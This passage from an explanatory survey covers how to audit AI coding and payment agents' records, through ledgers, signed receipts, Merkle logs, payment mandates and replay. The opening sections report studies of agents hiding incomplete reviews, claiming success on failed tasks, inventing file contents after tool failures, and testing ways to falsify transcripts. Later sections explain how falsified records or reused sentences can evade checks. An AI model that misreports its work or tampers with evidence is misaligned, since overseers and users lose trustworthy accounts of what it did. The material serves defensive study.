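In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents that had to delegate work to subagents read more files. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the agents whose reviews were still incomplete hid the gap. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The planning agent in the web-shop example passed on "40 of 40" without verifying it.

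Other studies use different denominators, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked at failed customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failures in an airline setting and 47% in a retail setting, or about one in ten of all runs. In a telecom setting, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. This suggests that a second observer helps, but Advani says more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

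*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, though the episodes became less common overall. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice.

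Some false reports begin with a tool failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) put obstacles in the way of 11 agents and found deceptive reporting in all of them. In one example, an agent couldn't download a file, so it invented the contents, saved them and reported success. But *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's reply makes it explicit, and mostly invent values when they have to infer the failure. A harness that always returns a clear error message could therefore prevent some false reports.

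Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to falsify them.

### Records with a single author

Smyth and colleagues could identify false claims because they had transcripts to compare them with. That comparison is only as reliable as the software that writes the transcripts. If the software failed to record that an agent had read a file, the agent's truthful claim to have read it would look false.

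Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. Thirteen had no such record, and three had a log that met part of the requirement but still depended on trusting that software. On a finer scale, fourteen had either no lasting session record or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal operation.

Language models did this audit by reading the source code, and they had to cite a file and line for each judgement. A model from a second company repeated it and also found no framework that met the requirement. The human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit left out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

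SWE-agent's records leave out rejected tool calls, and they lack 37 of the 412 calls that GPT-5.5 made in 28 runs. SWE-agent rejected 21 of these because the model had sent several at once and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. The rejected calls never took effect, so their absence matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what changed in the code, but it could mislead one who wants to know whether the agent ever tried to do something forbidden.

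### What readers can get from such a record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader can learn from a harness's record by running five coding harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen repair tasks of at most seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses.

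Three models then read the records of the first 140 runs. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, and quote passages as evidence. They also had to label each passage as either the agent's own narration or supported by something else, such as a tool's output. A script checked these labels by finding where each passage appeared in the record.

| Reader | Named the fault correctly | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence the script found corroborated |
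|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% |

The records were useful, since readers who had just the final code named the fault in only 3% to 17% of runs. But all three overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. On the GPT-5.5 runs, where the team had predicted the same pattern, Claude Sonnet 5 overrated its evidence by 30 points.

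Even the figures in the last column are too high, because they include tool output that the harness itself had copied into the record. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from text the harness had not written. All of these passages were in two files the researchers supplied: the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code.

The team also tested whether readers notice a falsified record. It altered copies of 115 records, deleting a message from 46, changing one in 28 and adding one to 41. To make the edits less obvious, it refined them until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Human volunteers gave three verdicts on each of the same records. All readers saw one copy at a time.

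| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Copies with a deleted message flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records, including honest ones. If 100 out of 1,000 records were false, it would flag about 85 of them along with 375 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 false records and 47 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged copies with a deleted message hardly more often than clean copies.

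The 28 records that aider falsified while it was running all passed their own hash-chain check, and readers also found them hard to judge. When asked whether each record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 with an invented sentence, in which the agent claims to have run all the tests successfully. It rejected only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, and it also rejected 5 of 13 honest records. When asked only what had happened in the run, the same model quoted the invented sentence as the agent's report every time.

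Advani found a similar weakness in models that judge whether an agent completed its task. On the customer-service tasks, no combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 equals guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so better tools for reading the record can help. But no tool can detect a missing event from the record if the harness removed it without leaving a trace.

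### Comparing two accounts in both directions

Dai and colleagues therefore added a separate program that keeps its own ledger of the run. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the program observes both. All traffic with the model passes through a proxy, which logs every request and reply. The program also logs each process's start and exit code, and every file that changes. A hash chain links the entries, and a public service timestamps the latest one.

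Suppose that the coding agent in the web-shop example honestly reports one failing test, but its harness falsifies the record:

| Step | Ledger | Harness's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model requests a test run | Same |
| 2 | Result: 37 of 40 passed | No entry |
| 3 | Model changes the code | Same |
| 4 | Model requests a test run | Same |
| 5 | Result: 39 of 40 passed | Same |
| 6 | Model: "One test still fails." | Same |
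| 7 | No entry | Model: "I ran the tests again and all 40 pass." |

The first check looks for each ledger entry in the record. It finds that the result in step 2 is missing, which is an omission. The second check looks for each record entry in the ledger. It finds that the sentence in step 7 never came from the model, which is a fabrication. If the harness had instead changed "39" to "40" in step 5, the changed entry would have no match in the ledger.

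Both checks compare text without judging its meaning. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the file into entries. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as a note that it didn't carry out the last action.

The checks don't test whether an entry is true. If the model itself had written the false sentence in step 7, the sentence would appear in both accounts and neither check would detect it. Most of the misreporting described earlier is of this kind. The ledger still helps, because it contains the result "39 of 40" and no third test run, so an auditor can refute the claim without relying on the harness.

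### Results on records the rules had not seen

In the 28 falsified aider records, the checks found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences. But the researchers knew in advance what to expect there. An auditor gets a single record, without a clean copy beside it, and needs rules that somebody fixed before the record arrived. The next tests came closer to this:

| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Clean records flagged |
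|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five formats | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three formats | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two further formats | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |

In the first test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions that the team had named beforehand, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms arose because the harness often doesn't send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so that output appears in the record but not in the model traffic. The team had named this exemption for one format and extended it to two more after reading the records. That reduced the false alarms to 1, but this figure doesn't measure how the rules perform on unseen records.

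For the second test, the team committed all rules and exemptions before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They also correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean SWE-agent records. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, and the runs covered only fourteen tasks.

A rule that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the team compared 199 clean records from the first two tests with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the checks flagged all 199.

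The third test applied the same rules to cline and opencode and found 52 of 56 alterations, but that total depends on a correction to the scoring. The team's preregistered script couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions there. With the export decoded, the same check found all 8.

Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's entries, and had it try to insert 100 fabrications undetected. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same run, and all of them passed the original check, which only tests whether a text occurs somewhere in the ledger. For example, an "all tests pass" message that was true early in a run could be reused at the end, after a later change had broken something.

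A stricter version of the check lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record. After a one-line repair, it stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacking model knew about the repair. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original check had passed.

The second writer, a proxy, adds little overhead. It delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The necessary data take up 1.08 times as much space as the records, though the team's software used 2.78 times as much because it stored duplicates.

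### What passes outside the two observation points

The exemption for the last tool output leaves a gap where a dishonest harness could benefit from altering the record. The checks missed only one rewrite on the first three GPT-5.5 formats, and it changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final test output. The only other record of that result is the test process's exit code, which normally distinguishes success from failure. The exit code would contradict a false "40 of 40", but not a change from "37 of 40" to "39 of 40", since both are failures.

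The checks also don't cover the prompts that a harness writes, because no second party can confirm what they should contain. A fabricated user instruction could therefore go undetected, which matters if the dispute is about what the company ordered.

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The team tested this in 14 runs by replacing failing test output with passing output before it reached the model or the record. In the 11 runs where a test failed, the false output entered the model traffic, so comparing the record with that traffic would have found no discrepancy. Checking exit codes revealed the false output in all 11 runs and raised no alarms in 14 honest runs. In two runs, the fault remained in the code. Claude Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the record alone, but when it also had the ledger, it concluded that the agent had fixed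 the fault. These are only two cases, but they suggest that auditors should run the mechanical checks and not just give a model more material.

All of this assumes that the harness can't bypass the observation points or write to the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team enforced this by blocking every network connection except the one through the proxy. Without such a barrier, the ledger may be incomplete even if no one has altered it.

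### Who keeps the ledger

An auditor who uses the ledger has to trust the operator of the sandbox where the agent runs, because the operator keeps the ledger. The database blocks the programs that write to it from changing or deleting entries, but the operator owns the database and can remove that protection. In the web-shop example, the supplier gets paid only if all tests pass. If the supplier runs both the harness and the ledger, both of the company's accounts come from the same interested party.

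The model's provider may have an independent copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two formats they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copy covers only the model traffic, so an operator could still falsify the exit codes and file changes. Without an outside copy, the ledger can show that the harness's record conflicts with the operator's, but it can't prove to a third party which is right.

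The study covers short coding jobs by single agents at one operator. In a group, each agent's harness would need a second writer, and the auditor would have to combine the ledgers. When the planning agent orders the payment, the ledger would contain the order and any reply, but the transfer happens outside the sandbox, on the payment service's computers. To prove that it took place, the auditor needs evidence from the service, such as a signed receipt.

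## Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

When the coding agent runs the tests, the test tool observes the call from outside the agent's harness. If the tool signed what it observed, neither the agent nor the supplier running the agent could forge the result. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) builds a protocol called Sello on this idea. The called service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's position in a form only its owner can decrypt.

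Sello is a draft design by one independent researcher. It has a reference implementation, but by Figuera's own account no service uses it.

### One test run, step by step

Sello distinguishes the agent's owner, who wants to know what the agent did, from the operator, who runs it. In the web-shop example, let the company be the owner and the supplier the operator, and suppose that an independent firm runs the test tool. The parties hold these keys:

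| Party | Secret key | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Company | decryption key | read the receipts |
| Issuer of the agent's access token | signing key | vouch for the company's public key |
| Test tool | signing key | sign receipts |
| Operator of the service registry | signing key | vouch for the list of services' public keys |
| Coding agent | none of these | |

The second test run then goes as follows:

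1. The coding agent calls the test tool and presents its access token, a signed file that entitles it to make the call. The token also contains the company's public encryption key and can list the logs to use.
2. The test tool checks the issuer's signature on the token. If the agent had swapped in a different encryption key, this check would fail.
3. The tool runs the tests, of which 39 pass, and fills in the receipt.
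4. It encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own secret key.
5. It sends the result to a public log, which returns a proof that the log contains it.

The receipt has these fields:

| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | identifier derived from the token | company |
| Action | type of call | company |
| Input and output | a hash of each | company |
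| Status | success, error or denied | company |
| Time | according to the test tool's clock | company |
| Extra fields | anything the service wants to add | company |
| Signing key | identifier of the test tool's key | everyone |
| Token reference | hash of the access token | everyone |
| Log | web address of the log | everyone |
| Format | protocol version and type of signature | everyone |

To rebuild the trail, the company hashes the token and searches the log for every receipt with that hash. It checks that each receipt names this log, that the log's proof is valid, and that the signature matches the test tool's public key in the registry, then decrypts the receipt. In the example, it would find two receipts, one for each test run, although the coding agent recorded only one run.

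The receipt doesn't contain the figure 39, so the company has to get the test result elsewhere, for instance from the test tool, and compare it with the hash. If the output were only a count, the company could instead hash all 41 possible counts and see which one matches. The status field could also mislead a hasty reader, because "success" presumably means the call worked, even if a test failed.

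Someone who steals the test tool's signing key can sign false receipts and date them before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time the log recorded each receipt. Once the registry lists the key as revoked from a certain time, the company rejects any receipt signed with that key and logged from that time on. It still accepts false receipts logged between the theft and the revocation time.

On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A signed receipt is 467 bytes, however long the input and output are, and the company could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera ran these tests with a simulated log on the same machine, so the times exclude network delays and any wait for a real log to add the entry.

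### The log as a tree of hashes

A hash chain would force the company to go through every later entry to confirm that one receipt is in the log. Public logs use a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the log hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighbours:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

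The root depends on every entry. To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the log supplies an inclusion proof consisting of $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The company computes $h_3$ from its receipt, combines it with $h_4$, then combines the result with $h_{12}$ and finally with $h_{5678}$. If the final hash matches the published root, the receipt is in the tree. Each further hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a log with a million entries needs about $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ hashes, or 640 bytes.

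A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier visit. Suppose the company noted the root, $h_{1234}$, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The log supplies $h_{5678}$, and the company checks that the old root and this hash together give the new root. If the log had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the check would fail. For other sizes the log must supply a few more hashes, but the number still grows very slowly.

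Neither proof stops a log operator from keeping two trees. The operator could show the company a tree with both test runs and the auditor a tree without the first one. Each reader would get valid inclusion and consistency proofs for its own tree, and only comparing the two roots would reveal the difference. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) created ten such forks in a log of 10,000 events. Their verifier detected none of them from the log alone, but detected all ten when it compared the roots with copies published elsewhere.

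Witnesses make this comparison for everyone. A witness is an independent party that receives each new root from the log and signs it if it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. It doesn't examine what the entries mean. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If at most one of four witnesses is dishonest and readers require three signatures, two conflicting trees can't both get enough, for the same reason as with Castro and Liskov's four replicas.

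Witnesses don't check the log's answers to queries either. If the log contains twenty receipts for a token but returns only ten, those ten still come with valid proofs, and the company can't tell that the others exist. Figuera discusses three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the company could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee completeness by any of them. Rekor, the existing public log it uses as a reference, may not support searches by token.

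### Actions without receipts

If an agent calls no service, there is no receipt. For example, the coding agent may have rewritten two failing tests between the runs instead of repairing the program. Sello would provide no receipt for those edits, because they change files on the supplier's machine. An empty log may mean the agent did nothing or worked without calling any participating service.

Figuera proposes that selected services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a gap would suggest someone was suppressing receipts. But the operator may be able to block the heartbeats too, and even an unbroken series wouldn't reveal an edit to a local file.

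Services can also sign false receipts. If the supplier ran the test tool, it could sign a receipt for "40 of 40" that passes every check. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and expects false receipts to stand out because a real action would also produce receipts from the other services involved. That helps little when only one service took part, as in a test run.

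A service can sign the same event twice, so Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they match on everything, including the time to the second. Two genuine payments made in the same second could then count as one, unless something in the requests, such as a request number, makes their hashes differ.

The main limit at present is that services have no reason to take part. They would have to run extra software and publish evidence that a customer might use against them. Figuera hopes for regulation, for payment systems that pay only services that issue receipts, or for customers willing to pay more for receipts. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic logging in high-risk systems, but as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it doesn't require cryptographic protection for the logs.

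### Signing on the agent's side

An operator can introduce signed records without cooperation from the services an agent calls. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, places a wrapper between the agent and its tools. For each call, the wrapper hashes the input and the result, and a small local service signs both hashes together with the tool's name and the time. Separate audit programs read these receipts and raise an alarm if the agent departs from its instructions.

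Gupta reports faster detection than with ordinary log monitoring, but the figures contradict each other. Detection time falls by 12.4% in the text, but from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds in the results table, which is 45%. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the table. These results are too unreliable to support any claim about how well the system works.

The Agent Flight Recorder also runs on the operator's side. It chains the events, combines every hundred of them in a Merkle tree, and publishes a 32-byte fingerprint on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. This adds about 48 microseconds per event and would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. Until the recorder publishes the next fingerprint, somebody who takes over the machine can still rewrite the latest events, up to 100 seconds' worth at one event per second.

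The recorder can capture what a called service never observes, such as which rule allowed an action, who approved it, and which documents the agent had read. If another agent delegated the task, the entry also contains the hash of the delegation event in that agent's log, so an auditor can trace the request from one log to the other. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim for completeness, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

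The systems differ in whom an outsider has to trust:

| System | Who creates the record | Whom an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's receipts | local service beside the agent | whoever controls that machine |
| Agent Flight Recorder | operator's recorder | the operator for what goes in; the blockchain for what happens to it afterwards |
| Sello | called service | the service for what goes in; the registry, the log and its witnesses for the rest |

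IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft standard, describes receipts that typically come from a proxy between the agent and the tool. Such a receipt is independent evidence only if someone other than the operator runs the proxy. The earlier experiments on falsified records showed how useful a second record can be, but the operator kept that record too.

### Records that both sides sign

A receipt from the payment service binds only the payment service. The company and the service may want a joint record with both signatures, such as "the company ordered 200 euros and the service paid them". Either the planning agent or the payment service has to sign first, and the other can then add its signature, keep the finished record, and send nothing back.

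Sending more messages doesn't solve this problem, which cryptographers call the fair exchange problem. At the start, neither side has a usable record with the other's signature, and at the end both should have one. Some message must be the first to give one side what it needs, and that side can then stop. Even if both agree to send at the same moment, either can send nothing. Because a participant may stop on purpose, the uncertainty arises even if every message gets through, unlike in the case of the lost confirmation, where the network caused it.

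A trusted third party can solve it by collecting both signatures and releasing them together. It can also stay out of the way unless something goes wrong:

1. The planning agent sends a signed promise, which counts as its signature once the third party confirms it.
2. The payment service replies with its real signature.
3. The planning agent sends its own real signature.

If the third message never comes, the payment service gives the third party the promise and its own signature, and the third party completes the record for both. If the second message never comes, the planning agent asks the third party to cancel the exchange. The third party has to remember which request came first, so that it never both cancels and completes the same exchange, and both sides have to be able to reach it eventually.

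To account for a past payment, each side mainly needs the other's signature. The payment service can protect itself by refusing to pay without a signed order. The company has no such protection, because it has to send the order before there is anything to confirm. Sello doesn't remove this imbalance. Figuera recommends that services answer the agent at once and publish the receipt in the background. If a service crashes or withholds the receipt after answering, the action has no receipt.

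In Signet, another project Figuera describes, the tool server has signed its responses with its own key since version 0.4. But Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving service, so Sello may be less unusual in this respect than the table suggests.

### Signed mandates for payments

Large companies have taken multi-party signatures furthest in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, the current version, 0.2, came out on April 28, 2026, when Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards. The alliance's working groups, with chairs from companies such as Mastercard, Visa, Google and OpenAI, are now using it as a starting point.

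AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose the company uses AP2 to pay the supplier, and an employee is present to approve the purchase:

1. The supplier signs an offer, called the checkout: one bug fix, 200 euros.
2. The planning agent prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises this purchase, and the payment mandate authorises the payment. Each is tied to the signed offer by its hash.
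3. An ordinary program without a language model displays them to the employee, who signs both.
4. The provider of the company's payment credentials checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The supplier checks that the checkout mandate matches its offer and has its payment processor collect the money.
6. The supplier and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, whether they accepted or refused.

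UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes the version for online shops, in which the buyer's signature also covers the seller's. The seller therefore can't claim later that the buyer agreed to a different price. The firms that handle the payment see only the hash of the offer. To stop them from guessing the contents by hashing likely offers, AP2 requires a type of signature that includes randomness.

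If nobody will be present, the employee signs an "open" mandate in advance. It contains the planning agent's public key and limits such as "at most 200 euros, to this supplier". The agent later signs the final mandates, and the recipients check them against the limits. AP2 requires ordinary code for all such checks because it treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker.

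The agent also must not present another open mandate until it has a signed refusal of the previous one. This guards against paying twice, but an agent whose receipt gets lost has to wait. Since the rule binds the agent, someone else has to detect violations.

In a dispute, an auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that the offer, mandates and receipts belong together. If they do, these documents serve as evidence of what the user and each participant saw. The supplier could still take the signed mandate and withhold its receipt, as in any exchange without a third party. But the payment processor must also send its receipt to the credential provider, so someone other than the supplier would usually have evidence of the payment. This protection disappears if one company plays several of these roles, which AP2 allows. The protocol also doesn't specify how long participants must keep the documents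 or how an auditor can obtain them.

In the web-shop case, every signature could be valid even though one test still fails. The open mandate limits the amount and the recipient, and the planning agent treats all 40 tests as passed. AP2 lets developers define further conditions, so the company could perhaps require a receipt from the test tool showing that all 40 tests passed. Someone would first have to define that condition and write the code to check it.

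AP2 has seen little practical use so far. The software company Lumar (2026) found only early pilots and no verified production use by third parties as of July 28. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent that bought a real cup of coffee on a consumer's instructions, but the purchase used Verifiable Intent, a separate standard that Google developed with Mastercard to be compatible with AP2. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on October 2 that sellers, banks and card networks still don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

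## Checking a log by running the work again

Signatures and receipts show who stated what, but not whether a participant acted correctly on the information it had. If the participant is an ordinary program, an auditor can check this by rerunning it on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. In the web-shop example, anyone with the files from the second test run can rerun the 40 tests on them and should again see 39 pass.

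*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) turned this idea into a protocol in which group members audit each other. Like Castro and Liskov's replicas, the programs must be deterministic, which language models usually aren't.

### How participants audit each other

Let every participant in the web-shop job be an ordinary program for now. Each keeps a hash-chained log, and a few other participants act as its witnesses. Unlike the witnesses of a public log, they read the entries and repeat the work. When the coding program asks the test tool for a run, PeerReview works as follows:

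1. The coding program enters the request in its log and signs the log's latest fingerprint. It sends this signed fingerprint, called an authenticator, along with the request.
2. The test tool enters the request and the authenticator in its own log. It returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own.
3. Each side forwards the other's authenticator to the other's witnesses.
4. The witnesses regularly ask for the new part of each log and check that all the authenticators they hold fit on one chain.
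5. Each witness starts a reference copy of the program from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones.

If the outputs differ, the witness can prove the fault to anyone, because the authenticator ties the faulty program to the log entries. If the coding program receives 39 passes and reports 40, the replay exposes the change because the reference copy reports 39. If it leaves the first test run out of its log, its witnesses can detect the omission because they hold the authenticator it sent with that request. PeerReview can therefore detect some omissions as long as the other party to the exchange is not faulty, which a hash chain alone can't do.

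A participant might also keep two logs. In one of the paper's examples, a server with 10 units of storage grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client receives a normal answer, and the server could show each one a log of only that client's exchange. The witnesses hold authenticators from both exchanges, and these can't all belong to one chain.

### Guarantees and assumptions

PeerReview distinguishes between exposing a participant, which requires proof, and suspecting it because it hasn't answered. A slow participant can clear itself by answering later. The guarantees are:

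- *Completeness:* If a participant breaks the protocol in a way that affects a non-faulty one, even through a chain of messages, all non-faulty participants eventually expose or permanently suspect it or an accomplice. They also permanently suspect anyone who never acknowledges a message from a non-faulty participant.
- *Accuracy:* No non-faulty participant ever exposes another non-faulty one or suspects it for ever.

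"Completeness" here refers to catching faults, not to recording every event. A fault that affects only other faulty participants can stay hidden.

The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

1. The programs are deterministic.
2. A message between non-faulty participants eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. The hash function is sound.
4. Every participant has a signing key tied to its identity, and nobody can forge its signature.
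5. The witnesses have a reference copy of each program and can start it from a saved state.
6. Each participant is itself non-faulty or has at least one non-faulty witness.

If the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still doesn't expose anyone wrongly. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel mention in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that such evidence can also settle disputes where two participants accuse each other of failing.

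### Detecting faults or masking them

Consensus protocols such as Castro and Liskov's prevent a false result from one replica from taking effect, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty. PeerReview works even when most participants are faulty, provided that each faulty participant has at least one non-faulty witness, but it detects a fault only after the damage is done. Haeberlen and colleagues say that detecting faults afterwards isn't enough where they do irreversible harm, such as when a cash machine pays out money. A company that can't recover 200 euros from its supplier should therefore have the test result checked before it pays.

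A group that masks faults can also use PeerReview to find its faulty replicas and repair them before there are too many to mask.

Auditing takes computing time because every participant repeats the work of those it watches. With two witnesses per participant, a file server's capacity fell to about a third, although it almost recovered during short bursts when the witnesses postponed their audits. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds per request on 2007 hardware.

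Network traffic limits the size of the group. Adding five witnesses per participant to an email system raised traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. If up to 10% of participants may be faulty, each participant needs a tenth of the group as witnesses to guarantee that every detectable fault is caught. Each participant's traffic then grows with the square of the group's size. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that home broadband connections could support at most about 130 participants under this requirement.

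Accepting a tiny risk raises this limit considerably. With ten randomly chosen witnesses, the probability that all ten are faulty is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}.$$

In a group of 10,000, the chance that this happens to any participant is about one in a million, so each participant needs only 10 witnesses instead of 1,000. If participants also forward only a random selection of authenticators, the email system could grow beyond 10,000 participants.

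### Why language models don't repeat themselves

To replay a coding agent, the witnesses would need its harness and its model. The harness is ordinary code, so they can replay it using the model's logged replies as inputs. That would catch a harness that dropped or changed a reply, but it wouldn't show whether the replies came from the model.

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it uses random numbers from a formula that starts with a value called the seed. For programs that use random numbers, PeerReview saves the seed so that the replay draws the same numbers.

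Even with the same seed, or at temperature 0, the outputs may differ because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, for a total of 1,000. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

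*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes differences between runs to the way servers group requests into batches. It rejects the common explanation that the parallel units of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation that produces a model's scores normally gives identical results when a server processes exactly the same set of requests again. But the size of a batch affects how the software splits up long sums, so a user's scores vary slightly with how many other people are using the server. The same token usually still has the highest score, but if two are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

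In the lab's test, Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For example, the software always cuts a sum over 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. The lab had put little effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible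 RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, another widely used inference program.

With deterministic inference, a witness can compare two outputs byte for byte. But results may still change with a different chip or software version, so the witness needs the same setup as the provider.

### Accepting small differences

Customers who rent an open model from a hosting company also need to check which model it ran, because the company could save money by running a cheaper version. Reproducing the output exactly is often impractical because hosts use different chips and software, so researchers have developed checks that accept rounding differences but reject output from a different model.

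These checks are faster than the original run because a verifier that already has the text can compute scores for every position in one pass, while a model writing the text must produce it one token at a time.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. At every 32nd token, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. The verifier recomputes these activations and compares each number's exponent (its order of magnitude) and digits. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart.

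At most 28 exponents differed between honest runs on different chips and software. At least 67 differed when the provider had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when it had used a different model. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. For Llama 2 13B, it took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

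*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of computers it didn't control, and checked randomly chosen outputs with TOPLOC. It rewarded providers for valid work and penalized them for invalid work. Providers couldn't tell which outputs the project would check, so cheating on any output was risky.

TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues say the margin is narrow when a provider calculates with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A weakness that matters more for an account of past actions is that the provider can write any text it likes, or have a cheap model write it, and then run the right model over the result to get a fingerprint that matches perfectly. An operator could insert "I ran the tests again and all 40 pass" into the coding agent's transcript this way.

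### Checking the choice of each token

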